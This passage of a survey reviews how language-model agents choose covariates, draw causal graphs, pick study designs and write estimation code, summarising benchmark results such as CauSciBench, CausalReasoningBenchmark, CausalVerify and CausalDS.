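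Given a causal graph, a standard algorithm can find a valid adjustment set without a language model. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) acknowledges this, but uses the task to test ways of choosing among a model's answers. The paper scores answers with its own strict version of the backdoor criterion, because the scoring program released with an earlier benchmark does not enforce the first condition, that the set contain no descendants of the treatment. That program can therefore accept a set that contains a mediator.

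### CATE-B, an agent that draws the graph

*Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot* (Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues, 2025) describes CATE-B, which combines a graph with literature retrieval. The user uploads a table and asks a question in plain English. A causal discovery algorithm looks for independences in the data and returns a graph, in which some links have no direction because the data fit either one. For each of these links, CATE-B retrieves scientific abstracts and passes them to a language model, which proposes a direction and gives a written explanation and a confidence score c between 0 and 1.

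Several adjustment sets usually meet the backdoor criterion, and CATE-B picks the one that depends least on doubtful arrows. It takes each valid set in turn, reverses the arrows that the language model directed, one at a time, and checks whether the set still meets the criterion. If it doesn't, that arrow is critical for the set. The cost of a set Z is the uncertainty of its most doubtful critical arrow:

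cost(Z) = max (1 − c) over the arrows critical for Z

Berrevoets and colleagues call the set with the lowest uncertainty the minimum uncertainty adjustment set. Suppose a study estimates a drug's effect on the length of the hospital stay. Older patients get the drug more often, and age makes patients weaker, which prolongs the stay. The backdoor path is drug ← age → weakness → stay, and adjusting for either age or weakness would block it. The language model assigns 95% confidence to the arrow from age to the drug, but only 60% to the arrow from weakness to the stay, because a long stay also weakens people. If that second arrow runs the other way, weakness is a consequence of the stay and so of the drug, and adjusting for it is wrong, while adjusting for age would still be right. The uncertainty is 0.4 for weakness and 0.05 for age, so CATE-B adjusts for age.

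This rule is sensible, but it covers only part of what can go wrong. It treats every arrow that the discovery algorithm directed as certain, and it doesn't account for arrows missing from the graph. Because it uses the language model's own confidence scores, it assigns almost no uncertainty to an arrow that the model gets wrong with high confidence. It also can't account for unrecorded confounders, because they aren't in the graph.

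A test on data about sodium and blood pressure shows how much one covariate can change an estimate. The true effect of sodium was 1.05. Five of six discovery algorithms led to adjusting for age alone, and most estimators then came fairly close to the true effect, several at about 0.97. The sixth algorithm led to also adjusting for proteinuria (protein in the urine), which is a collider because both sodium and blood pressure affect it. All nine estimators then gave a negative effect, several close to −0.97, which would mean that sodium lowers blood pressure.

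CATE-B also lets users skip the graph and adjust for every column. With this option, seven of the nine estimators got the sign of the effect wrong on the same data. These experiments varied the discovery algorithm and the estimator, so they provide little evidence about how well the language model chooses the direction of arrows.

### How well language models draw arrows and read papers

Other tests suggest that language models draw too many arrows. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), agents could run a limited number of simulated experiments to work out an unknown graph. The best language model had an F1 score of 31.7%, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. A classical algorithm scored 42.7% and a random baseline 23.6%. The classical algorithm drew too few arrows but got more of them right. An extra arrow can lead to needless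 adjustment or make a harmless variable look like a mediator.

Models also have more difficulty recognising some causal roles than others. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) tested them on abstract descriptions of which variables are correlated and which are independent. Colliders were always the hardest role to identify and confounders the easiest, for both weaker and stronger models. This is a problem when choosing covariates, because a model that mistakes a collider for a confounder will include it in the adjustment set.

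An LLM agent that retrieves papers can still misread them. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2026), the best model reached an average F1 of only 0.535 when extracting causal relationships from academic writing. The relations extracted also depend heavily on the model. *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* gave four language models the same instructions and the same 9,978 abstracts on a type of cancer drug. Human experts judged 85% to 100% of each model's sampled relations correct, but any two of the four graphs shared only 6% to 11% of their combined relations because each model selected different facts. Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph means assuming there is no direct effect, so two agents could read the same papers, report mostly true relations and still choose different adjustment sets.

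### How often models choose the published controls

Acharya, Zhang and colleagues tested how well models choose covariates in *CauSciBench* (ICML 2026), a benchmark of more than 300 questions. The questions come from published studies, textbook examples with well-known datasets, and synthetic data with invented background stories. Each question comes with a data file and a description, from which the team removed hints about the method or estimand. One example asks how education affects earnings, using an American survey of young men. The model has to choose the method, treatment, outcome and control variables, write and run the code, and interpret the result. An effect estimate counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference estimate.

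Acharya and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-Next-80B and Grok 4 Fast, all well behind today's best models. They prompted the models in four ways. With direct prompting, the model gives only an answer. With chain of thought, it reasons step by step before answering. With program of thought, it reasons by writing code. With ReAct, it alternates between reasoning and actions such as running code, which makes ReAct the closest of the four to an agent.

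For OpenAI's models on the published studies, the scores were as follows (in %).

| Model | Method (F1) | Treatment | Outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.9 | 83.9 | 92.6 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| o3 | 64.6 | 83.0 | 94.7 | 51.9 |

The models nearly always identified the outcome variable, which the question more or less names, but they chose the right control variables only about half the time. The stronger models were much better at choosing a method but hardly better at choosing controls. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's and o3's scores was 47 points for methods and three points for controls.

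The method scores for GPT-5-mini (F1, in %) also show how much easier textbook and synthetic questions are.

| Prompting | Published studies | Textbook examples | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60.6 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| Chain of thought | 53.8 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| Program of thought | 49.6 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| ReAct | 51.8 | 82.5 | 65.8 |
| Average | 54.0 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

Real data have more variables, need more cleaning and come from more complicated designs. Models have probably seen analyses of the famous textbook datasets in training, which may also explain part of the gap. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) calls for tests that rule out such memorisation. On the published studies, asking directly worked better than more elaborate prompting. With ReAct and chain of thought, o3's code ran to completion less than half the time.

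*CauSciBench* identifies the choice of method as the main bottleneck in its abstract and adds the choice of controls in its poster. In uncertain cases, the models tended to use ordinary least squares, a regression of the outcome on the treatment and controls. This regression gives the causal effect only if the controls remove all confounding, so defaulting to it makes the choice of controls even more important.

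Scoring a model's choice of controls against a published list can be too harsh, because different sets may work equally well. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) accepts any set that includes the necessary controls and no harmful ones. GPT-5.3 met that standard on 71% of 174 questions. It left out a necessary control four times as often as it included a harmful one.

### The Coronary Drug Project

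An earlier study examined a single question from the Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of heart drugs that ran from 1965 to 1985. Among the men who received only a placebo, mortality was 13.1 percentage points lower in those who took their pills reliably than in those who didn't. A placebo can hardly reduce mortality that much, so confounding must explain nearly all of the gap. In 1980, the trial's investigators adjusted for the covariates they thought relevant, but this only reduced the gap to 9.4 points. Later analyses with better covariates and methods reduced it to 2.5 points.

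Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested whether language models could identify the confounders that experts had chosen for this question. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview between October and December 2024, so the results don't cover newer models. They tested 172 variables, including 60 that were very unlikely to be confounders, such as hair loss and the date a patient joined the study. In the direct prompt, they asked whether a variable was a confounder. In the indirect prompt, they asked separately whether it was related to taking the pills and whether it was related to mortality.

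When asked indirectly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview labeled most variables as confounders, whether or not experts agreed. Claude applied the label to 80–86% of the variables experts had selected and 65–74% of those they had rejected. If half of all candidates were real confounders, Claude's label would raise the probability that a given variable was a confounder only from 50% to about 54%. GPT-4o labeled fewer variables as confounders, but it applied the label most often to variables that experts had considered and then removed.

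The indirect prompt explains some of this. A variable counted as a confounder if the model said it was related, even just statistically, to both pill-taking and mortality. Mediators and colliders meet that condition too. An agent that used the same rule to choose covariates would therefore adjust for variables that bias the estimate, even if it answered every question correctly.

When asked directly, the models recognised most confounders on the 1980 list but did much worse on those that experts added in 2016. All of the additions were repeat measurements, during the trial, of conditions and medicines that the investigators had also recorded at the start. Timing is part of the difficulty, as it is with obesity and physical activity. A medicine that a patient takes in the second year can affect whether he keeps taking the trial pills, but it can also result from how he took them before.

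The answers were also unstable. Huntington-Klein and Murray ran each prompt ten times with Claude and GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for 63% of variables when asked directly and for 40% when asked indirectly. The models classified each variable as always, sometimes or never a confounder. Changing the order of the answer options changed Claude's classification of 37% of variables and GPT-4o's classification of 66%. For 16% of variables, GPT-4o switched from "always" to "never" or the reverse.

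### Newer tests of graphs and confounder lists

Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed for Causal Inference?*, had GPT-4o and o1 draw whole causal graphs for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. They used four kinds of prompt with GPT-4o and one with o1, and ran each three times, for 15 graphs in total. They then checked the graphs against seven risk factors from a common cardiovascular risk score. None of the graphs included race, and seven included the other six factors. All three of o1's graphs also left out cholesterol, even though high cholesterol is a main reason for prescribing statins.

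One GPT-4o graph had an arrow running both ways between statins and cholesterol, which a causal graph doesn't allow. Cholesterol before treatment affects whether a statin is prescribed, and the statin affects cholesterol afterwards, so the graph needed separate variables for cholesterol before and after treatment. In one run, GPT-4o also cited ten papers, four of which didn't exist.

The risk score is a weak standard for confounding because it lists predictors of disease, and a predictor that doesn't influence who gets a statin needs no adjustment. Counting variables also doesn't show whether the arrows in a causal diagram are right. Aziz and Brookhart still concluded that these models could help with brainstorming but could not replace an expert's judgment.

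In May 2026, the German company Pharos Labs compared two general models with its own product, Regulaido, which retrieves regulatory documents. The comparison, reported in *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis* by Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk, used a working paper from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefit of medicines. The working paper reduces 160 candidate variables to 28 confounders for treatments of relapsing multiple sclerosis.

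| System | Share of the 28 confounders found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 | 43% | not reported |
| Regulaido | 89% | 100% |

Precision here measures how well a system avoided variables that IQWiG had excluded. Claude's list included insurance status and time since the last relapse, which IQWiG had excluded. The two general models also got 22% of their references wrong, often by inventing titles, while Regulaido invented none.

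The vendor's test favours its own product, since a system that searches regulatory documents may find IQWiG's reasoning or even its list. The test also counts it as an error to include a variable that IQWiG excluded, although one of these, a recent relapse, could plausibly influence both the choice of drug and the course of the disease. But the results for Claude don't depend on how good Regulaido is, and they resemble the 2024 pattern, in that Claude's list included most of the variables the experts wanted and many they didn't.

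Agents also need to recognise when variables have no causal relationship. In *CausalNHANES*, Gao, Lin and Hu (2026) gave nine models 20 scenarios each, based on a large American health survey, in which the right answer was that no causal relation existed. Every model, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, claimed a causal relation at least once. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the models lack genuine causal reasoning goes further than this result allows, because a model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time would still have an 88% chance of failing at least one of 20. The finding does matter for an agent that considers hundreds of variables, because even a small error rate would put several false arrows in its causal diagram.

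### When experts disagree

All of these tests except CausalNHANES score models against experts' choices, which are an imperfect standard. Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that they can't prove the experts right when a model disagrees with them. Expert opinion can also change considerably, as it did for the Coronary Drug Project. The 1980 list included 24 measurements from follow-up visits, but Debertin and colleagues removed 19 of them for lack of evidence when they drew a causal graph with experts' help in 2024. The models often called these 19 variables confounders. Huntington-Klein and Murray count this as a disagreement with experts, but it also matches the view of the 1980 experts, whose paper the models had probably seen in training.

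Disagreement is common in current work too. *Causal diagrams to evaluate sources of bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, says that scientists on the same team who disagree about an analysis often have different causal structures in mind. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models in scenarios of HIV*, six specialists rated the causal explanations that language models gave about HIV treatment. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), their agreement was 0.44 overall, 0.54 for questions about associations, and 0.33 for questions about what would have happened under a different treatment.

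Poor agreement with one expert list is therefore weak evidence that a model's covariates would bias an estimate. But expert disagreement doesn't justify answers that change with the order of the options. If a model calls a variable a confounder when that option is listed second but not when it is listed third, one of the answers is wrong, whichever experts are right.

Huntington-Klein and Murray compared lists instead of estimates, but an analyst could also use the placebo data to test a model's list of covariates without choosing between experts. The true effect of taking a placebo reliably should be close to zero, so the analyst could adjust for the listed covariates and see how much of the 13.1-point gap remains. A remaining gap near 2.5 points would be some evidence for the list, even if it matched no expert's. It wouldn't prove that the list is good, because two biases can cancel out.

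### What an agent adds

An agent's over-long list can still be useful as a list of candidates. Claude Opus 4.5 found 25 of IQWiG's 28 confounders in one attempt, and a person can strike out a bad suggestion more easily than think of a missing one. Suggested variables that aren't in the dataset can be the most valuable, because they show what the analysis can't adjust for. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* gives models the main details of four published studies and asks which unmeasured confounders could have affected the results. Even a model that only repeats what it has read can save time, since most studies include many variables whose relationships are already known.

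An agent can write down a reason for every arrow or covariate, whereas many of the studies that Tennant and colleagues reviewed didn't report the adjustment set their graph implied. A written reason gives a reviewer something specific to check, such as whether a laboratory test really came before the treatment. But the reason may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A reviewer also has to look up every reference, because models have often invented them.

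Agents also make it easier to compare several graphs. Digitale (2021) recommends that human analysts do this when more than one graph is plausible, and that they be open about the uncertainty. The team doesn't need to settle which graph is right if the estimate hardly changes across the plausible graphs, but if it changes sign, they should tell readers which arrow is responsible.

### What SurroPilot's inspector checks

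Some systems check an agent's covariates automatically before the analysis starts. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) presents an agent for clinical trials that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an early marker, such as a blood test. The user describes the data in plain language, and a language model recommends the marker and the covariates with a short reason for each. The same model then compares each chosen variable with the uploaded dataset. If a name is wrong or the data are missing, it sends the list back for correction, and this repeats until every variable passes.

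The inspector checks whether the variables exist in the data, not what causal roles they play. It catches an invented column or a misspelt name, but it passes a mediator or a collider if the column exists. Li and Wei tested SurroPilot on a trial of HIV drugs in which the marker was the count of CD4 immune cells after 20 weeks. If the model had also listed that count as a covariate, its name and data would have been in order. Because the inspector is the same model working in the same conversation, it would probably share a misunderstanding about what a variable means.

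Randomisation in that trial removed confounding between the drug and the outcome, but not between the CD4 count and the outcome, so the choice of covariates still mattered. In 100 runs, Li and Wei compared the model's choices with ten covariates that experts had selected. GPT-5.4 chose 88% of the experts' covariates on average, but 43% of its choices weren't on their list. Qwen2.5-14B, a small older model that a hospital could run without sending patient data to an outside company, chose only 33%. Any of these lists could pass the inspector, even one that left out two thirds of the experts' covariates.

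SurroPilot leaves the causal judgment to the user, who has to confirm the variables before the analysis runs. But the system is meant to let researchers without specialist training in causal inference do this kind of analysis, and they may not recognise a collider among the variables.

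## Choosing a study design and writing the estimation code

The covariate lists in the previous section are all for one design, which compares treated and untreated people who are alike on the recorded covariates. This design fails if the records lack an important confounder. Researchers then look for a situation where something unrelated to the patient's condition influenced who got the treatment. An agent that runs a whole study has to recognise such a situation, choose a design that fits it and write code that estimates the effect correctly.

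### Three designs that can do without a full list of confounders

An instrumental variable changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose the hospital sends a random half of its doctors a reminder about the pneumonia drug. Their patients get the drug 60% of the time, and 20% of them die. Among the other doctors' patients, 40% get the drug and 21% die. Write Z = 1 for patients whose doctor got the reminder and Z = 0 for the rest. The estimated effect is the difference in mortality divided by the difference in drug use:

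(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0]) = (20 − 21) / (0.6 − 0.4) = −5 points

This is a local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect among patients who got the drug only because of the reminder. The estimate is correct only if the reminder did not discourage any doctor from prescribing and affected mortality solely through the drug. Economists call the second condition the exclusion restriction.

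Regression discontinuity uses a cut-off. Suppose the hospital gives the drug to every patient with a severity score of 70 or more and to nobody below 70. Patients who score 69 and 71 are almost equally ill, so a sudden drop in mortality at 70 is probably due to the drug. The analyst fits one curve to mortality below the cut-off and another above it. The gap between the curves at 70 is the estimated effect for patients near that score. The estimate depends on the bandwidth, which is how far from 70 a patient's score can be for the patient to be included. It is valid only if nothing else changes at 70 and doctors don't raise patients' scores to get them the drug.

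Difference-in-differences compares changes over time between groups. Suppose some hospitals adopt the drug in January and their mortality falls from 22% to 16%, while mortality in other hospitals falls from 20% to 19%. The estimate is (16 − 22) − (19 − 20) = −5 points, and it applies to the hospitals that adopted the drug. It is right only if mortality would have changed equally in both groups without the drug, an assumption called parallel trends. Analysts can check whether the trends were parallel before January, but not whether they would have stayed parallel afterwards without the drug.

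### How Causal AI Scientist chooses a design

*Causal AI Scientist* (CAIS), which its developers presented at ICML 2026, is an agent that automates this choice. The user supplies a dataset, a description of it and a question in plain English. A language model works out what the variables mean and then follows a decision tree, which the developers lay out in CAIS's *Agent Architecture and Decision-Making Process*:

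1. If someone assigned the treatment at random, CAIS uses methods for experiments.
2. If not, and the data follow the same units over time, CAIS looks for a policy change and uses difference-in-differences if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a cut-off and uses regression discontinuity, or falls back on general methods for repeated measurements.
3. If the data cover each unit only once, CAIS looks for an instrument. If it finds none, it adjusts for covariates.

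The order of the questions can rule out the best design. The hospital with the cut-off at 70 has one record per patient, so its path through the tree as drawn skips the question about a cut-off. That path leads to covariate adjustment, which can't work here because the cut-off leaves no overlap. Elsewhere the documentation ranks regression discontinuity above both instruments and adjustment, so the program may behave differently from the diagram.

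After choosing a method, CAIS tests the method's assumptions. It checks whether the groups in an experiment resemble each other, whether trends were parallel before a policy change, whether people bunch on one side of a cut-off, whether an instrument changes treatment and whether the treated and untreated groups overlap in their covariates. If a test fails, CAIS picks another method, and it estimates the effect once a method passes. In the hospital example, the overlap test should reject covariate adjustment, and CAIS might then find the cut-off.

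This loop catches some bad choices, but each test covers only the part of an assumption that can be tested with data. A strong instrument can still violate the exclusion restriction, and CAIS has to rely on the language model's judgment to rule that out. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad design will pass by luck. If three invalid designs each independently had a 30% chance of passing, at least one would pass 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). In the documentation's example, the agent proposes adding control variables that change over time after a test shows that earlier trends were not parallel. This risks controlling for mediators of the policy's effect.

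According to the project's README, *causal agent*, CAIS runs each method from predefined code templates. Like Netflix's oci-agent, it avoids the errors models make when writing statistical code from scratch. On CauSciBench, the benchmark by Acharya and colleagues, CAIS had the best average performance across model families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, although some frontier models did better with other prompting methods. A decision tree probably helps weaker models most, since stronger ones may generate the right questions without one. The developers still advise users to check the question, the reasons for the chosen method and whether the result is plausible.

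### Naming a design and specifying it

An analyst who chooses an instrumental-variable design must also specify which column is the instrument, which controls it needs and whose treatment effect the result describes. CausalReasoningBenchmark, by Sawarni and colleagues, scores these choices separately. The current version has 174 questions on 139 datasets, which come from three textbooks and 73 research papers, mostly from leading political science journals.

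The test used GPT-5.3 with reasoning switched on. The model was given the question, the data and a description of the columns, and it could run Python. It had to return an estimate with a standard error, along with a form that specified the design.

| Part of the design | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of design | 81% |
| Estimand | 75% |
| Treatment variable | 87% |
| Outcome variable | 96% |
| Controls | 71% |
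| Details such as the instrument or cut-off | 91% |
| Everything | 38% |

The model got all six parts right only 38% of the time, mostly because it had six chances to make an error. If its errors in the six parts had been independent, the figure would have been similar, at about 33%.

In 24 of the failures, all from one textbook dataset on home visits to infants, the model mistook an observational study for a randomised trial. The word "assignment" in the question seems to have misled it. The simplified code in CAIS's documentation similarly treats a dataset as probably experimental if a variable name contains "random" or "assignment". The model may also have recognised the data, which came from a randomised trial that researchers later altered to make it observational. It named the right type of design for 141 of the other 150 questions.

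The other pattern is arguably a difference in terminology. For 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model called the effect at the cut-off a local average treatment effect (LATE), while the benchmark calls it a conditional average treatment effect (CATE). Some economists also call it a LATE, and the label doesn't change the estimate. If the graders had accepted LATE, the share of fully correct designs could have risen from 38% to at most 54%.

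Other errors were more serious. One study examined how having sisters affects men's attitudes to gender roles. Families with many daughters may differ from others in several ways, so the researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 identified the treatment and the outcome but missed the instrument, and its plan was to adjust for covariates instead. For a study of parliamentary gender quotas and health spending, the model left out all five country characteristics that the reference analysis controls for.

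The estimates were better than the designs. Half of the estimates were within 13.5% of the reference, and 83% fell inside the reference analysis's 95% confidence interval. The model's estimate and the reference were statistically significant in opposite directions in only 1% of cases. Excluding the single randomised trial, the results varied widely by design.

| Design | Median error of estimate | Type correct | Everything correct | Questions |
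|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate adjustment | 4% | 40% | 30% | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | 10% | 94% | 60% | 67 |
| Regression discontinuity | 21% | 95% | 11% | 44 |
| Instrumental variable | 50% | 86% | 36% | 22 |

The model chose the wrong type of design most often when the correct one was covariate adjustment, yet its estimates for those questions were the most accurate. Treating the infant data as a trial presumably did little harm to its estimate because the covariates made little difference to the result. With instrumental variables, half the estimates were off by at least 50%. For regression discontinuity, part of the error may come from reasonable differences in bandwidth. Sawarni and colleagues accept only one design per question, though they acknowledge that others may be defensible.

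They conclude that specifying the design is the bottleneck and computing the estimate is secondary. But GPT-5.3 always computed its estimates from its own designs, so the test can't show how they would have turned out if it had been given the correct ones.

### Code that runs and returns the wrong number

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, supplied models with the right design to see how much that helps. They score an analysis at four layers:

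1. Method recognition, which is whether the model names the right type of design.
2. Design specification, which covers the estimand, the role of each variable and the assumptions.
3. Execution, which is whether the code runs.
4. Recovery, which is whether the code returns the quantity it should.

Passing one layer doesn't guarantee passing the next, so the four scores are never combined. Method recognition is also tested on descriptions of 259 real economics papers, but the reference labels for these come from a vote among language models, so the tests that run code are more informative.

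In the simpler of these tests, each model gets 100 synthetic datasets, each with a research question and a description, and has a single attempt to write an R program for each. The benchmark computes a reference estimate from the same dataset, using a fixed estimator for each study design. A model's estimate counts as correct if it is within 50% of the reference. Zhang and colleagues use this reference instead of the true effect built into the simulation because chance can move even a perfect analysis away from the true effect. The reference estimate differed from the true effect by 10% or more in 58 of the 100 datasets.

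The seven original models made 700 attempts, and the code ran in 426 of them. Of those, 66 (15.5%) failed verification, 40 because they gave an estimate outside the 50% range and 26 because they gave no identifiable estimate of the effect.

| Model | Code ran (of 100) | Correct (of 100) | Correct if the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 79% |
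| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 | 98% |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Kimi (moonshot-v1-128k) | 45 | 10 | 22% |

Most of the stronger models were nearly always right when their code ran. Kimi and GPT-4o produced 51 of the 66 failures, and the other five models failed in 15 of 303 cases (5%). Zhang and colleagues later tested Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4, which failed in 3% and 8% of the cases where their code ran. Some models had low totals partly because the test's limit on response length cut off their answers, including 55 of Gemini's 100.

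A 50% margin is generous, since an estimated 7-point reduction in mortality would pass when the reference was 5 points. The failure rate is 15.5% with this margin, 27.2% with a 10% margin and 14.1% with a 100% margin, so few of the failures were just outside the 50% margin.

Many of the errors came from reporting the wrong number from an analysis that looked sound. A difference-in-differences regression produces several coefficients, and only the one for treated units after the policy change estimates the effect. The first stage of an instrumental-variable analysis estimates how much the instrument changes treatment, and a hurried reader can mistake that coefficient for the treatment effect. In event studies, which follow an outcome such as a share price around the date of an event, some models reported effects over the wrong period or on the wrong scale.

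The written answer does little to reveal such errors. Zhang and colleagues used a simple keyword search to find the direction of effect stated in each answer. The stated direction matched the true one in 68% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones.

An early version of the benchmark included a regression discontinuity task on which all nine models wrote code that ran. GPT-4o and DeepSeek both estimated an effect of 5.075, more than three times the reference estimate of 1.428. Both had called the standard package rdrobust on data so restricted that the effective sample was only about 21 observations. Because they made the same mistake, using one model to check the other would not have revealed it.

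The programming language matters too. On 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and o3 returned a wrong result in 1 of 60 analyses that ran in R, but in 14 of 58 that ran in Python. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model's error rate in one language may not hold in another.

### What happens when the model gets the right design

The second test pairs each of 23 real papers with a synthetic dataset, or twin, that has the same structure. A model reads about the paper's research question, data and setting, then commits to a design. The benchmark stores a digital fingerprint of that design before the model is shown anything about the twin, much as researchers preregister a study. In a new session, the model gets its design back, along with the names and types of the twin's columns, and writes a Python program that carries it out. The benchmark runs the program on 20 versions of the twin.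 On each version, the estimate must be within half a standard error of the reference, and the standard error must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference standard error.

Nine models met this standard in 15.0% of cases when they chose their own designs. The share rose to 51.5% when Zhang and colleagues gave them the reference design and its conventions, such as units, sample rules and the standard error formula. The share of correct point estimates alone rose from 21.1% to 53.6%, so the conventions for standard errors don't explain the gain.

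Even with the reference design, the models failed in 48.5% of cases, probably mostly because their code didn't run. In the 66 model-paper combinations where the code ran with both designs, the reference design raised the success rate from 36% to 98.5%. This comparison over-represents easier tasks and models that code better, but it suggests that estimation is rarely the problem once a model has the right design and working code. The rules also made coding unusually hard, because they barred statistical packages, allowed only one attempt and withheld error messages. A normal agent would read the error message and try again.

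A pilot with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the same. With the reference design, its code ran and gave the right answer on every version of all six twins. When it chose its own designs, it named the right type for all six papers but got only three of the twins right. For a study of forced labour in colonial Peru, its design differed from the reference on four critical points, including the sample and the estimand. The code implemented that design faithfully but gave the wrong answer on all 20 versions of the data, so a reviewer who checked only whether the code matched the plan would have found no error. On another twin, the program stopped itself because the model had planned to use more trading days than the data contained. The team excluded the sixth twin because the benchmark's units were ambiguous. The model's estimate there was about 1,055 times the reference, although its statistical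 significance was almost the same.

Telling a model it failed helps more when its code didn't run than when the code ran but gave wrong answers. After one round of feedback, models got the right answer on at least one version of the twin in 23% of cases where the code had not run, but in only 7% of cases where it had run and the answer was always wrong. In a real study, nobody could tell the model that its estimate was wrong, because there would be no reference estimate.

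The benchmark has weaknesses of its own, which Zhang and colleagues report in unusual detail:

- Claude models built the reference designs and the twins, and the two Claude models in the test did best with them. Without those two, the reference design still raised the success rate from 9.3% to 39.4%. But on the two newest of six additional papers, only the Claude models gained anything.
- The team changed the scoring of the first test three times after collecting most of the answers. These changes lowered the share of analyses that ran but were wrong from 56.1% to 15.5%, though the ranking of the models stayed the same.
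- The models' designs passed in 75% of cases, but only after reviewers had discarded many mismatches on points that the papers' descriptions didn't settle. On the original verdicts, 12% would have passed.
- The tests don't cover covariate adjustment, propensity scores or differences between subgroups.

The 15.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often current agents write code that runs but gives a wrong number. The effect of supplying the design is better evidence, because each model was compared with itself on the same data.

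### Known statistical traps

Even with the right variables, an agent can fall for a well-known statistical trap. *Ice Cream Doesn’t Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 15 such traps with 75 simulated datasets. One trap is Simpson's paradox, the reversal that made the pneumonia drug look harmful overall. Each trap comes with five versions of the question, from the easiest, which names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, to the hardest, which gives no hints.

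The best of the ten models, o4-mini, scored 43% when it could write code and 41% when it had to answer directly from the data. With code, it scored 57% on the easiest questions and 33% on the hardest. GPT-4.1 gained more from writing code, rising from 25% to 37%, but some small models did worse because their code often failed. All ten models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current agents. The drop from easy to hard questions still matters in practice, because users need the agent's judgment most when they don't know which confounder to mention.

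Du and colleagues also gave three models data on a drink and changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was healthy when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it healthy every time, which was wrong half the time. Agents need variable names to work out what the data mean, but this result shows that a name can also lead them to ignore the data.

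### What newer models get right

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark generates a causal graph, a story that describes it and a dataset, so models can't have seen the questions in training. Some questions can't be answered from the graph and the data, and the model should decline to answer them.

All twelve models could read the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, and code or tool failures were the least common errors. The models differed far more in judging whether the data could answer the question. On questions with a single right answer, which include this judgment, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90% on a harder one. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69% and 85% respectively, but its provider's safety filters blocked some of its answers on the first exam. Even models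 that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. The questions are about the ATE, but without further assumptions an instrument identifies only the effect among people whose treatment it changes. In the reminder example, a model would make this error if it reported −5 points as the drug's effect on all patients. The code and the number would be right, but the number would apply only to the one patient in five who got the drug because of the reminder.

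Confidence intervals were the weakest part of the estimates. On both exams, the 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was sound but the interval was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra also had this problem on the harder exam, which is why it came fourth there despite its high score on the questions with a single answer.

In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), agents run their own experiments to find the direct causes of an outcome in a simulated system. When the effects were linear, 94.4% of traceable errors arose because the agent had not collected suitable evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the exact set of causes in 14 of 15 systems when given experiments that held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when the experiments let them vary. The model interpreted the results well but didn't detect or correct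 for the missing control.

GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and succeeded in all 15 systems. A written five-step procedure got three weaker models to run such experiments too, and they succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems. These systems had no hidden causes and the agents could intervene in them, so the task was easier in both respects than analysing hospital records.

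### Estimators that language models improve by trial and error

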